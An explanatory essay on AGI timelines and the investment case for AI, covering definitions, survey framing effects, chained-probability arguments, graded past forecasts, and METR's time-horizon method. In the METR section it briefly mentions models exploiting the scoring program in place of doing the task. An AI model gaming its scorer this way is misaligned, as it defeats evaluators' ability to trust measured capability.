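# Are AGI timelines and the case for investing on them well founded?

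## AGI, its expected date, and the argument for investing on it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does virtually all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Cognitive work is roughly what a person can do with a computer and a telephone, so an AGI might be able to design a house but not wire one. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., April 2025) reported that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies that train the most capable models, had all predicted AGI within five years. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips, data centres and power, partly because they expect AGI to come soon and to earn back what they spend. A person can accept either of these expectations without the other.

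### What counts as AGI

There is no agreed test for AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it in terms of "most economically valuable work". Dan Hendrycks and colleagues use ten cognitive domains from the psychology of intelligence and score each model as a percentage, with 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, lists both of these definitions and six more. In February 2026 an article in Nature argued that the best existing models already qualify. The philosopher Toby Ord, who mentions that article in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* and sets the bar somewhat higher, compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers in the valley can see the cloud plainly and pack ropes for it, and they start to argue about whether they are inside it only once the mist thickens.

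Transformative AI differs from AGI in that it is defined by an economic effect comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution, whatever the AI's design. A company could run an AGI in its own data centre, at a ruinous hourly cost, while the wider economy changed little.

Forecasters who want something nearer and easier to check use narrower milestones. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, defines one of these, the automated coder, in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). It exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A superhuman AI researcher is a bigger step, reached when the company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. Neither milestone directly measures whether AI can do the work of accountants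 or lawyers, but both matter because a company that has passed them can put its AI to work on building the next AI.

The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined answers gave even odds that by 2047 unaided machines could accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date for even odds was 2116.

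That is a gap of 69 years between two events that look nearly identical, since occupations consist of tasks. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to deployment in the economy, but both versions of the question told respondents, "Think feasibility, not adoption." Grace and colleagues do not know what produced the gap and suspect the framing. Respondents to the occupations question had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, which may have made automating every occupation look harder. Framing matters even when the definition stays fixed. On the tasks question, respondents who named a year for each given probability put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those who named a probability for each given year put it 34 years away. So a survey date for AGI can be off by decades even when respondents agree about AI.

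Other gaps between forecasts reflect the time AI takes to spread through the economy. A capability first exists inside one company, then appears in products, and only later affects productivity and employment. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

### What a timeline is

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date of a stated milestone. People usually quote a single number from it, and not saying which one causes much confusion. The mode is the most likely year. The median is the date by which the milestone has a 50% chance of having happened. The tails are the earliest and latest dates, which the forecaster considers possible but unlikely. AGI timelines have a longer tail on the late side, because AGI cannot arrive before today but could arrive a century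 from now. The mode therefore comes earlier than the median, sometimes by years.

Ord, in his essay for Forethought, examines a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, held in early 2026 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then, so an investor who needed AGI by 2028 would have about a 73% chance of losing. The median was 2030, and the middle 80% of the distribution ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

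*AI 2027* itself ran into the problem. It is a scenario, told in dated episodes, in which AI takes over AI research in the course of 2027, and many readers took that for the date its authors expected. It was their mode. At publication Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and that of a co-author, Eli Lifland, was 2031, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Lifland gave some of the history in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026): the story's timing had matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began to write, and the median then slipped. When the group released a new model in December 2025, The Guardian and other newspapers set the old mode beside the new model's output at median settings and reported a delay. Kokotajlo's median had in fact moved later, to the end of 2030, but the two figures in the newspapers measured different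 things. (Actual progress ran at about 75% of the scenario's pace, by the July 2026 estimate of Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*.)

The group's forecasts have since shortened again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all think the superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These are among the shortest timelines any forecasting group has published, yet they still leave a 35–65% chance that the second milestone comes later.

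### The seven premises

To get from rising test scores to a return on a data centre, an investor who is counting on AGI needs roughly the following.

1. Measured progress reflects general ability. Scores on tests of coding, mathematics and science have climbed steeply, and the premise is that skill at messier, untested work has climbed with them.
2. Current methods, or ideas that researchers soon find, can reach AGI. One candidate for a missing idea is learning on the job. A new employee improves over the first few months, whereas models plateau quickly, as the careers organisation 80,000 Hours observed in early 2026.
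3. The inputs keep growing until then, above all computing power, data and electricity.
4. AI speeds up AI research, so that each generation of models helps to bring on the next.
5. Capable AI quickly raises output. Businesses have to find uses for it and rearrange their work around it, and do so in years, not decades.
6. Those who pay for it keep enough of the gain. Rivals could instead compete the profit away, or users could turn to models that anyone may download and run.
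7. The money arrives before the assets wear out and the funding stops.

A short timeline depends on the first three premises. A very short one also depends on AI speeding up AI research. Lifland and colleagues' November forecast, for example, rests mainly on an estimate by the research group METR that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. The last three premises concern only the investment. AGI could arrive on the forecast date even if businesses adopt it slowly, five companies sell it at cost, and the chips that trained it are already obsolete.

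AGI timelines depend partly on the financial case for AI, even though they don't include profit, because someone has to pay for the inputs. AI has grown quickly by drawing chips, electricity and engineers away from other uses, and 80,000 Hours expects it to have used up most of the spare capacity by some point between 2028 and 2032. The next step up might then be a single model that costs $1 trillion or $10 trillion to train. If investors have not by then seen convincing signs that AI will replace human labour on a massive scale, they may stop funding it. Computing power would grow more slowly, and AGI would come later.

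### Multiplying the premises

Seven premises can be unlikely to all hold even if each is likely on its own. If each has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all seven are true is 0.8⁷, or about 21%. At 90% each, it is about 48%. Each premise would need about a 91% chance for the whole argument to have even odds.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, made a chain argument of this kind in earnest. Sanders was working at OpenAI at the time. They divided the path to AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour into ten steps and gave each a probability. These included 60% for inventing the algorithms, 40% for finding a way for machines to learn faster than people do, 16% for getting the running cost low enough, 60% for cheap and capable robots, and 70% for avoiding derailment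 by war. Multiplying all ten probabilities gives 0.4%. They concede that a framework which multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but answer that every step is necessary and that each probability already assumes the earlier steps succeed.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already described what tends to go wrong in such arguments in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His example was a forecast from August 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. The intermediate numbers are better evidence against Silver's method than the win itself, since one surprise does not refute a 2% forecast. Once Trump had cleared four hurdles, the method implied a 25% chance of clearing the last two, while prediction markets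 put it at 74%. A candidate who has cleared four hurdles is probably stronger than anyone supposed, and a forecaster who fixes the later probabilities in advance fails to account for that.

The seven premises are correlated in the same way. If AI does speed up AI research, researchers are more likely to find whatever ideas are missing, and if businesses adopt AI quickly, the revenue pays for more computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 75% chance that AI is the sort of technology its backers believe it to be. Each premise has a 95% chance of holding if they are right and a 35% chance if they are wrong. Each premise then still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all seven hold is about 52%, compared with 21% if they were independent.

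The link between AGI's arrival date and the profits from it can also work against the investor. If the missing ideas turn out to be simple, AGI comes sooner, but competitors also copy it sooner, which reduces profits.

Not every premise has to hold. Yudkowsky's second complaint is that people list steps as necessary when events can bypass them. AI speeding up AI research is one such step. Without it, AGI can still arrive through more chips and more human research, only later, so only the early dates in the forecast have to be dropped. But a delay that only shifts a forecaster's timeline can ruin an investor whose chips are ageing and whose loans are falling due.

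When an estimate multiplies the probabilities of separate steps, the result also depends on how many steps there are. Suppose the premise that the inputs keep growing looks 80% likely. If someone splits it into chips, data, electricity and skilled staff and gives each 80%, its probability falls to 41%. People are reluctant to write down 95%, so any claim looks doubtful once it is divided into enough steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate has this problem too. Their reasons for two of their ten numbers, the 60% for algorithms and the 40% for fast learning, both begin "Hard to say", and those two numbers alone reduce the final probability by about three-quarters.

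Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler described a related effect in *Support Theory* (1994): people judge a hypothesis less probable when the alternatives to it are spelled out. A list of seven premises may have this effect, because it spells out seven ways the conclusion could fail. This doesn't show whether people judge better before or after seeing the list. Someone who had never thought about the electricity supply perhaps should become less confident when it is pointed out.

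The probability that all seven premises hold is still the product of their probabilities, provided that each probability assumes the earlier premises are true. But nobody has good numbers for these conditional probabilities, so neither 21% nor 52% is a meaningful estimate. The list is more useful for finding the first premise that a particular sceptic rejects.

### Two ways to be sceptical

One kind of sceptic thinks AGI is far off, and so doubts one or more of the first three premises, or thinks that AI will do little to speed up AI research. The view that AGI is far off remains common among experts. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed a standing panel about AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every desk-bound occupation, at no more than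 five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such AI exists. If this happens, the median forecast date was 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening before 2039. The panel's forecasts of nearer-term progress have been too slow. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

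In August 2026, Ord told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that his median date for transformative AI was 2038, and that he could not rule out its arrival within nine months.

The other sceptic accepts that AGI may be near but still thinks the investment is unsound. This sceptic doubts only the last three premises: that output will rise quickly, that the firms that pay will keep the gains, and that the money will come in time. Someone with this view can accept all of the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues and still decline to buy the shares.

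People move between these positions, or leave one and keep the other. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said models were getting more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. By November 2026 he expected superintelligence by 2030, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a round-up that still found many sceptics. His new date leaves open whether companies that borrowed to build data centres in 2026 will get their money back.

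The evidence on when AGI will arrive is largely separate from the evidence on whether investing in it is sound. A record score on a hard test counts against the view that AGI is far off, but has almost no bearing on whether the company that set the record can charge for its model. If a data-centre operator went bankrupt, investors would learn a good deal about prices and debt, but very little about what the next model can do. Even if AGI is distant, the spending is not necessarily a mistake, because AI that falls well short of AGI also has paying customers.

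## How past forecasts of AI compare with what happened

In 2026, nobody can yet know whether a forecast of AGI by 2030 is right. But AGI forecasters usually also predict some of the steps on the way, such as test scores or new products, and the predicted dates for many of these have passed. If the steps keep coming later than predicted, AGI probably will too.

An intermediate prediction is worth grading only if the forecaster fixed its definition, date and probability beforehand. Definitions are easy to get wrong. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched its expert panel, LEAP, and reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The experts had actually estimated what percentage of the panel would choose the word "rapid" at the end of 2030. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected about a quarter of the panel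 to choose "rapid", would have given nearly the same number. After readers objected, the institute corrected both its report and the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

Probabilities let us compare forecasters who were each partly right. If one forecaster gave 80% to what happened and another gave 40%, the first did better by one bit, the base-2 logarithm of 80/40. One bit is weak evidence of skill, while ten bits, a ratio of about a thousand to one, would be strong evidence. AGI forecasters' records provide few bits of evidence so far, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

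### Forecasts that were too early

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. By 1985 they could not. Simon and Allen Newell had also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. When that deadline passed in 1967, people had reason to trust Simon's larger forecast less, eighteen years before it came due.

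In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Both dates have passed. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than when Hinton spoke. Hinton has since said that his remark was too broad and that he meant only the reading of images. Radiologists also perform procedures and advise other doctors, so they would still have work even if software read every scan perfectly.

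Makers of driverless cars repeatedly missed their deadlines. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for 2021 and closed its self-driving venture in 2022. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless service to the public in 2020, but only in part of Phoenix, and took about five more years to reach hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week. A car that handles 99% of situations still needs a driver for the rest. AGI may have a similar problem, since by definition it must also be able to do virtually everything.

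### The forecast that AI would write 90% of code

On 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he expected AI to be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that in twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all of it (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He did not say whose code he meant or how to count it.

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues made the best earlier measurement in *Who is using AI to code?* (2025). They trained a classifier to recognise AI-generated functions in Python code and ran it on 80 million contributions to GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. In December 2024, AI wrote about 30% of the functions that American developers contributed and 12% of those from China.

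The deadline passed in September 2025. Amodei told an interviewer soon afterwards that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that this held "on many teams". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written about seven months after the forecast, puts the share closer to 50% of the lines that Anthropic merged into its codebase. A minority of teams had reached 90%. The forecast didn't define which code counted, and including every script that someone ran once and threw away would have raised the company's figure, perhaps close to 90%.

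The share of code written by AI has kept rising. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, fourteen months after the forecast. Google put the AI-generated share of its new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in January that leading engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer wrote any code themselves.

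The numbers are lower outside the AI companies. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that AI agents started 17% of proposed code changes on GitHub in March 2026 and just over 40% in September. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports that developers surveyed by the toolmaker JetBrains put AI's share of new code at 47%. These sources count different things, and nobody has measured the share for the whole industry, but none of these broader figures is near 90%.

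Amodei's forecast was wrong about software in general, and still looks wrong more than a year after its deadline. For Anthropic alone, it was late by at least several months. That error is smaller than it sounds, because the company's share had been in the low single digits until February 2025. Redwood Research reads Amodei as giving about a 65% chance of success at Anthropic within six months, and so about 35% to a miss. A rival forecaster who had put 80% on a miss would have scored better by log₂(0.80/0.35), or about 1.2 bits.

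Even a correct forecast would not have shown how much faster the work went. Redwood Research guesses that engineers at a company where AI writes 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive, because AI also makes it easy to produce code of little value.

### Forecasts that were too late

In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. They expected the best score to reach about 13% by June 2022, but it reached 50%. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland admitted in July 2022 to having "badly underestimated" progress on MATH and on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Lifland's median date for AGI moved from 2060 to 2050.

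The Forecasting Research Institute held a larger tournament from June to October 2022 with subject experts and superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. Both groups again underestimated progress on mathematics tests. The superforecasters' median date for an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, was 2035, and the AI experts' was 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of that happening by 2025. The experts had given 8.6%, which was nearly four times as high but still low.

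AI researchers' forecasts in surveys have also moved toward earlier dates. In the 2022 survey, researchers gave even odds of machines doing every task by 2060. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, that date was 2047, so the expected wait had fallen from 38 years to 24. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. Sarma and colleagues note that the date for automating every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116 over the same period.

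The gap between the two dates shrank from 104 years to 69. Much of the gap probably comes from how the questions were framed. If respondents had held a settled view about when machines would match people, news about AI should have moved both dates by similar amounts, but one moved by 13 years and the other by 48. The direction of the change is therefore better evidence than its size. Part of the shift may also come from a different mix of respondents, since the 2023 survey drew on more conferences and journals.

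LEAP avoids that last problem by surveying the same people again. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters twice rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale that puts electricity, a "technology of the century", at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Three-quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

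The panel's most striking miss so far is in mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. In November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was proved with AI. An early proof does not strictly contradict a 60% forecast, but if the chance were the same every year, 60% by 2040 would be about 6% a year, and the proof came in the second year.

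Even so, the panel still expects AGI to arrive late. In spring 2026 its superforecasters, like its experts, gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, with a median year of 2047 if it does. That implies roughly a 40% chance by 2047. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AGI about a 21% chance by 2050, on a question that required the philosopher Nick Bostrom to affirm that AGI existed.

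*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* reports that in February 2026, about 2,000 people on Metaculus, a forecasting platform open to anyone, had a median forecast of 2033 for AGI. Different definitions of AGI explain some of the gap between 2033 and the expert panel's 2050. Experts who have repeatedly underestimated progress on tests may well be underestimating how soon AGI will arrive too. The inference is weak, though, because even if they misjudged the tests, they could be right that tests measure only part of what AGI would have to do.

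### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a good place to check a short timeline because it makes many numerical predictions with dates. Its lead author, Kokotajlo, had also written an earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader could have mistaken that forecast for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following years. One of its errors, which Kokotajlo has acknowledged, was to expect AI propaganda to be more effective than it has been.

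In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the new scenario's predictions for 2025. For each quantity, they estimated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario, where 1 meant on schedule and 0.5 meant half as fast. Their overall estimate, averaged over categories, was about 0.65. The individual predictions had a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, but they considered those figures a worse guide.

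The accuracy of the scenario's predictions varied widely. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, it predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The score reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted rise. OpenAI's sales were slightly higher than predicted, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June. Progress in the length of software task that AI can complete was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the authors' 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the curve they had published, which contained an error.

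The speed-up that AI gives to AI research was the furthest behind, at about 17% of what the scenario had predicted by then. The whole scenario depends on this speed-up. An average that combines it with data-centre construction and benchmark scores can be close to the prediction even when the speed-up is far below it.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the overall grade to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Some of the rise came from new data, but they had also dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the two grades are not directly comparable. They judged the scenario's early 2026 chapter, on the automation of coding, to be very close to what happened. The mid-2026 chapter was less accurate. It predicted that China would merge its AI projects into one national effort and that the leading American companies would be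 secure against certain attackers, but neither happened. The largest numerical error was in the forecast of how much the public would worry about AI.

In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, it had been the measure furthest behind. Their calculation relied on one estimate by METR, whose range for Anthropic's total speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times. *AI 2027* was a very good forecast if that estimate is right, but even a modest overestimate would mean that progress is still behind the scenario.

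### How the authors' medians moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published their changes of mind, which few forecasters do. Before *AI 2027*, their forecasts for AGI mostly moved earlier. Both define AGI here as AI that matches top human experts. Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was around 2070 in 2018, 2030 in late 2020 and 2027 from the end of 2022. Lifland's fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2032 at the end of 2024. The table shows the later changes, using figures from the AI Futures Project and from Lifland and colleagues.

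| Date of forecast | AGI: Kokotajlo | AGI: Lifland | Automated coder: Kokotajlo | Automated coder: Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | – | – | November 2027 | January 2030 |

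In August 2026 Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, gave only even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. In November the group changed its forecast again, to 2027.

One defense of these shifts is that forecasters should revise their estimates when they find errors or see new evidence. Lifland's median lengthened in 2025 after the team corrected its model and after evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. The medians shortened in April 2026 after new models completed longer tasks than expected, as the AI Futures Project explained at the time. The shifts were also small compared with the uncertainty the forecasters had stated. In August, Lifland's middle 80% range for the automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

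The other answer is that the method produces whatever the forecasters currently feel. In April, Kokotajlo found a new Claude model impressive and used his judgement to change a parameter in the forecasting model, cutting the length of task that an automated coder would need to manage from three years to one. In August, three ways of running the model gave Kokotajlo similar dates. The forecasters found this encouraging but conceded that they might have been "subconsciously biased" when they chose the inputs. Less than three months later, METR's estimate implied an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. The forecasters' most aggressive model-based forecast had given a speed-up that large by November a probability of less than 4%.

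A good forecaster cannot predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they should already have made it. Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed in 2021 that this limits how much a good forecaster's probabilities should move on average, which gives a statistical test of forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives probability *p* that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. The quantity *p*(1 − *p*) measures their uncertainty, and is 0.25 at 50% and zero at certainty. For a good forecaster, the squared changes in *p* add up, on average, to the fall in that quantity.

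Kokotajlo's probability of AGI by 2028 was about 50% in April 2025 and 27% in early 2026. If it was 65% in November 2026, the top of the group's range, the squared changes add up to 0.23² + 0.38², or about 0.20, while the uncertainty fell by only about 0.02. Lower figures from the group's range also give more movement than the fall in uncertainty justifies. This calculation is rough because the dates behind the percentages differ slightly. A single path also proves little, since real news sometimes points one way and then the other. But a forecaster whose answers to many questions moved like this would be overreacting.

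Other forecasters revised their timelines at the same times. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) covers people who had published at least two forecasts. Almost all who revised during 2025 predicted a later date for AGI than they had before, and everyone who revised between January and April 2026 predicted an earlier one. They saw the same evidence and read one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters would be.

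The evidence against the model seems stronger than the evidence against the forecasters. Lifland set the 2025 forecast for coding later than the model's output to allow for undiscovered errors, and that adjustment now looks right. In November the whole group abandoned the model's August estimate within weeks of contrary evidence. That was sensible, but it also means that a date from this model may last only until the next quarterly update.

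### Are capabilities forecast too late and effects too early?

Sceptics of the investment case often see a pattern in this history: people expect AI's capabilities later than they arrive, and its effects sooner than they do. Radiology fits this pattern well, and so does AI-written code if the effect is software output. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found across 718 firms that gains in coding did not fully carry over to output, because people still had to review the code. The 2022 tournament is an example of forecasting capabilities too late.

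A fairer test uses one group of people who forecast both. At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest collected predictions for the end of that year from 421 people. Most were fairly junior, and half expected AI to beat humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median predictions with the results.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
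|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Everyday computer use (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
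| Americans who named technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasts fit neither half of the pattern well. The capability forecasts were about right twice, too low twice and too high once. On effects, the forecasters expected about three times as much public concern as there was, but only about half the revenue. An outdated starting figure explains part of the revenue error. Epoch AI estimates that with the correct figure they might have forecast $19 billion, still far below the actual revenue.

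Driverless cars and Simon's 1965 forecast do not fit either, because the machines themselves fell short, not only their adoption. The direction of the error may have more to do with who made the forecast. The famous forecasts that expected progress too early came from people who build the technology, speaking in public and usually without probabilities, while those that expected it too late came from panels of generalists and academics. People also remember a builder's failed promise better than a panel's overly cautious median, so any list of well-known errors will overrepresent the builders' mistakes.

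The pattern still holds in a narrower form. AI has brought change later than promised where hospitals, roads or review procedures also had to change, but sales have come sooner because customers can buy a subscription quickly.

### What would discredit short timelines

Benchmark scores alone can't show whether short or long AGI timelines are more accurate. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later forecast the scores about equally well. Many people with long timelines also expect high scores but doubt that they mean much. A comparison that tests the two views also has to include what AI does at work.

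The comparison also has to include expired dates, meaning those that passed without the predicted event. A sound median has a 50% chance of expiring, and so does the new median that the forecaster then sets. The chance of four expiring in a row is one in sixteen. Musk's forecasts for driverless cars expired repeatedly, with the date staying about a year away. None of Kokotajlo's published medians for AGI has expired yet, since the earliest was 2027. His median has also come closer, from about ten years away in late 2020 to five in January 2026, and Lifland's went from 39 years away in 2021 to nine in January 2026.

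Several forecasts can soon be tested. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* reports that Musk has given the end of 2026 as a date for AGI. Kokotajlo estimated in August that AI was making coding at AI companies twice as fast, and that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months. If that continues, coding should be about three times as fast as without AI in January 2027 and nine times as fast in November 2027. Controlled experiments would test this better than staff surveys, which probably overstate the speedup.

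The superhuman AI researcher is forecast to arrive by the end of 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Such a slowdown would need to be defined now, or any pause by a company could be used to excuse a missed forecast.

Amodei made a larger forecast in the March 2025 talk. He was 70–80% confident that within two to four years, so by March 2029 at the latest, AI would be able to do anything a person can do on a computer, including tasks that take months. When Patel asked him about progress in 2026, he said it was roughly as he had expected, give or take "a year or two", which is a wide margin for a forecast of two to four years.

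Kokotajlo gave the automated coder a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030. If all of these dates passed without the predicted events, and the same people then announced new dates a year or two ahead, short timelines would deserve about as much trust as Musk's dates for driverless cars. The misses would be weaker evidence than the same number of independent errors, because one wrong assumption could cause them all. They would not refute Lifland's forecast, which gives the automated coder a 90% chance of arriving by October 2070.

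## What measured progress says about general ability

Forecasters who expect AGI soon usually extrapolate a trend in test results. They rely mostly on METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete and Epoch AI's single score, which combines many benchmarks. Both have risen steeply. The AI Futures Project called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. But a computer can mark most of the tasks behind these numbers, and AGI would also have to do work that no computer can mark.

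### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes two-hour tasks several times faster than a person would.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's paper, gives the example of speeding up a Python program with a graphics chip, which takes a specialist about eight hours. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Where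 it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. Each model then attempts every task six times using software tools, and a program scores the results. Staff check suspicious runs for cases where the model exploited the scoring program instead of doing the task.

METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

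Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 50%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

A 50% success rate can be an average of tasks a model always completes and tasks it always fails. METR first put GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

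A 50% success rate is also a low standard. *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, on Gary Marcus's Substack, argues that 50% is enough for a programmer who checks the output and discards the failures, but that unattended commercial use needs between 95% and 99.9%. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, but the formula gives a rough estimate. METR's 80% horizons are about a fifth as long as its 50% horizons, which makes β about 0.86. A model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% would then have a horizon of 2.4 hours at 80%, 24 minutes at 95%, and three and a half minutes at 99%. The 99% figure is the least reliable, since a few broken tasks in the set would be enough to distort it.

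### The latest horizons and their error bars

The table gives time horizons for some leading models. All but the last come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks. The last, for Claude Opus 4.6, comes from *METR Benchmarking*, which takes it from METR's data file.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
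| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | – |

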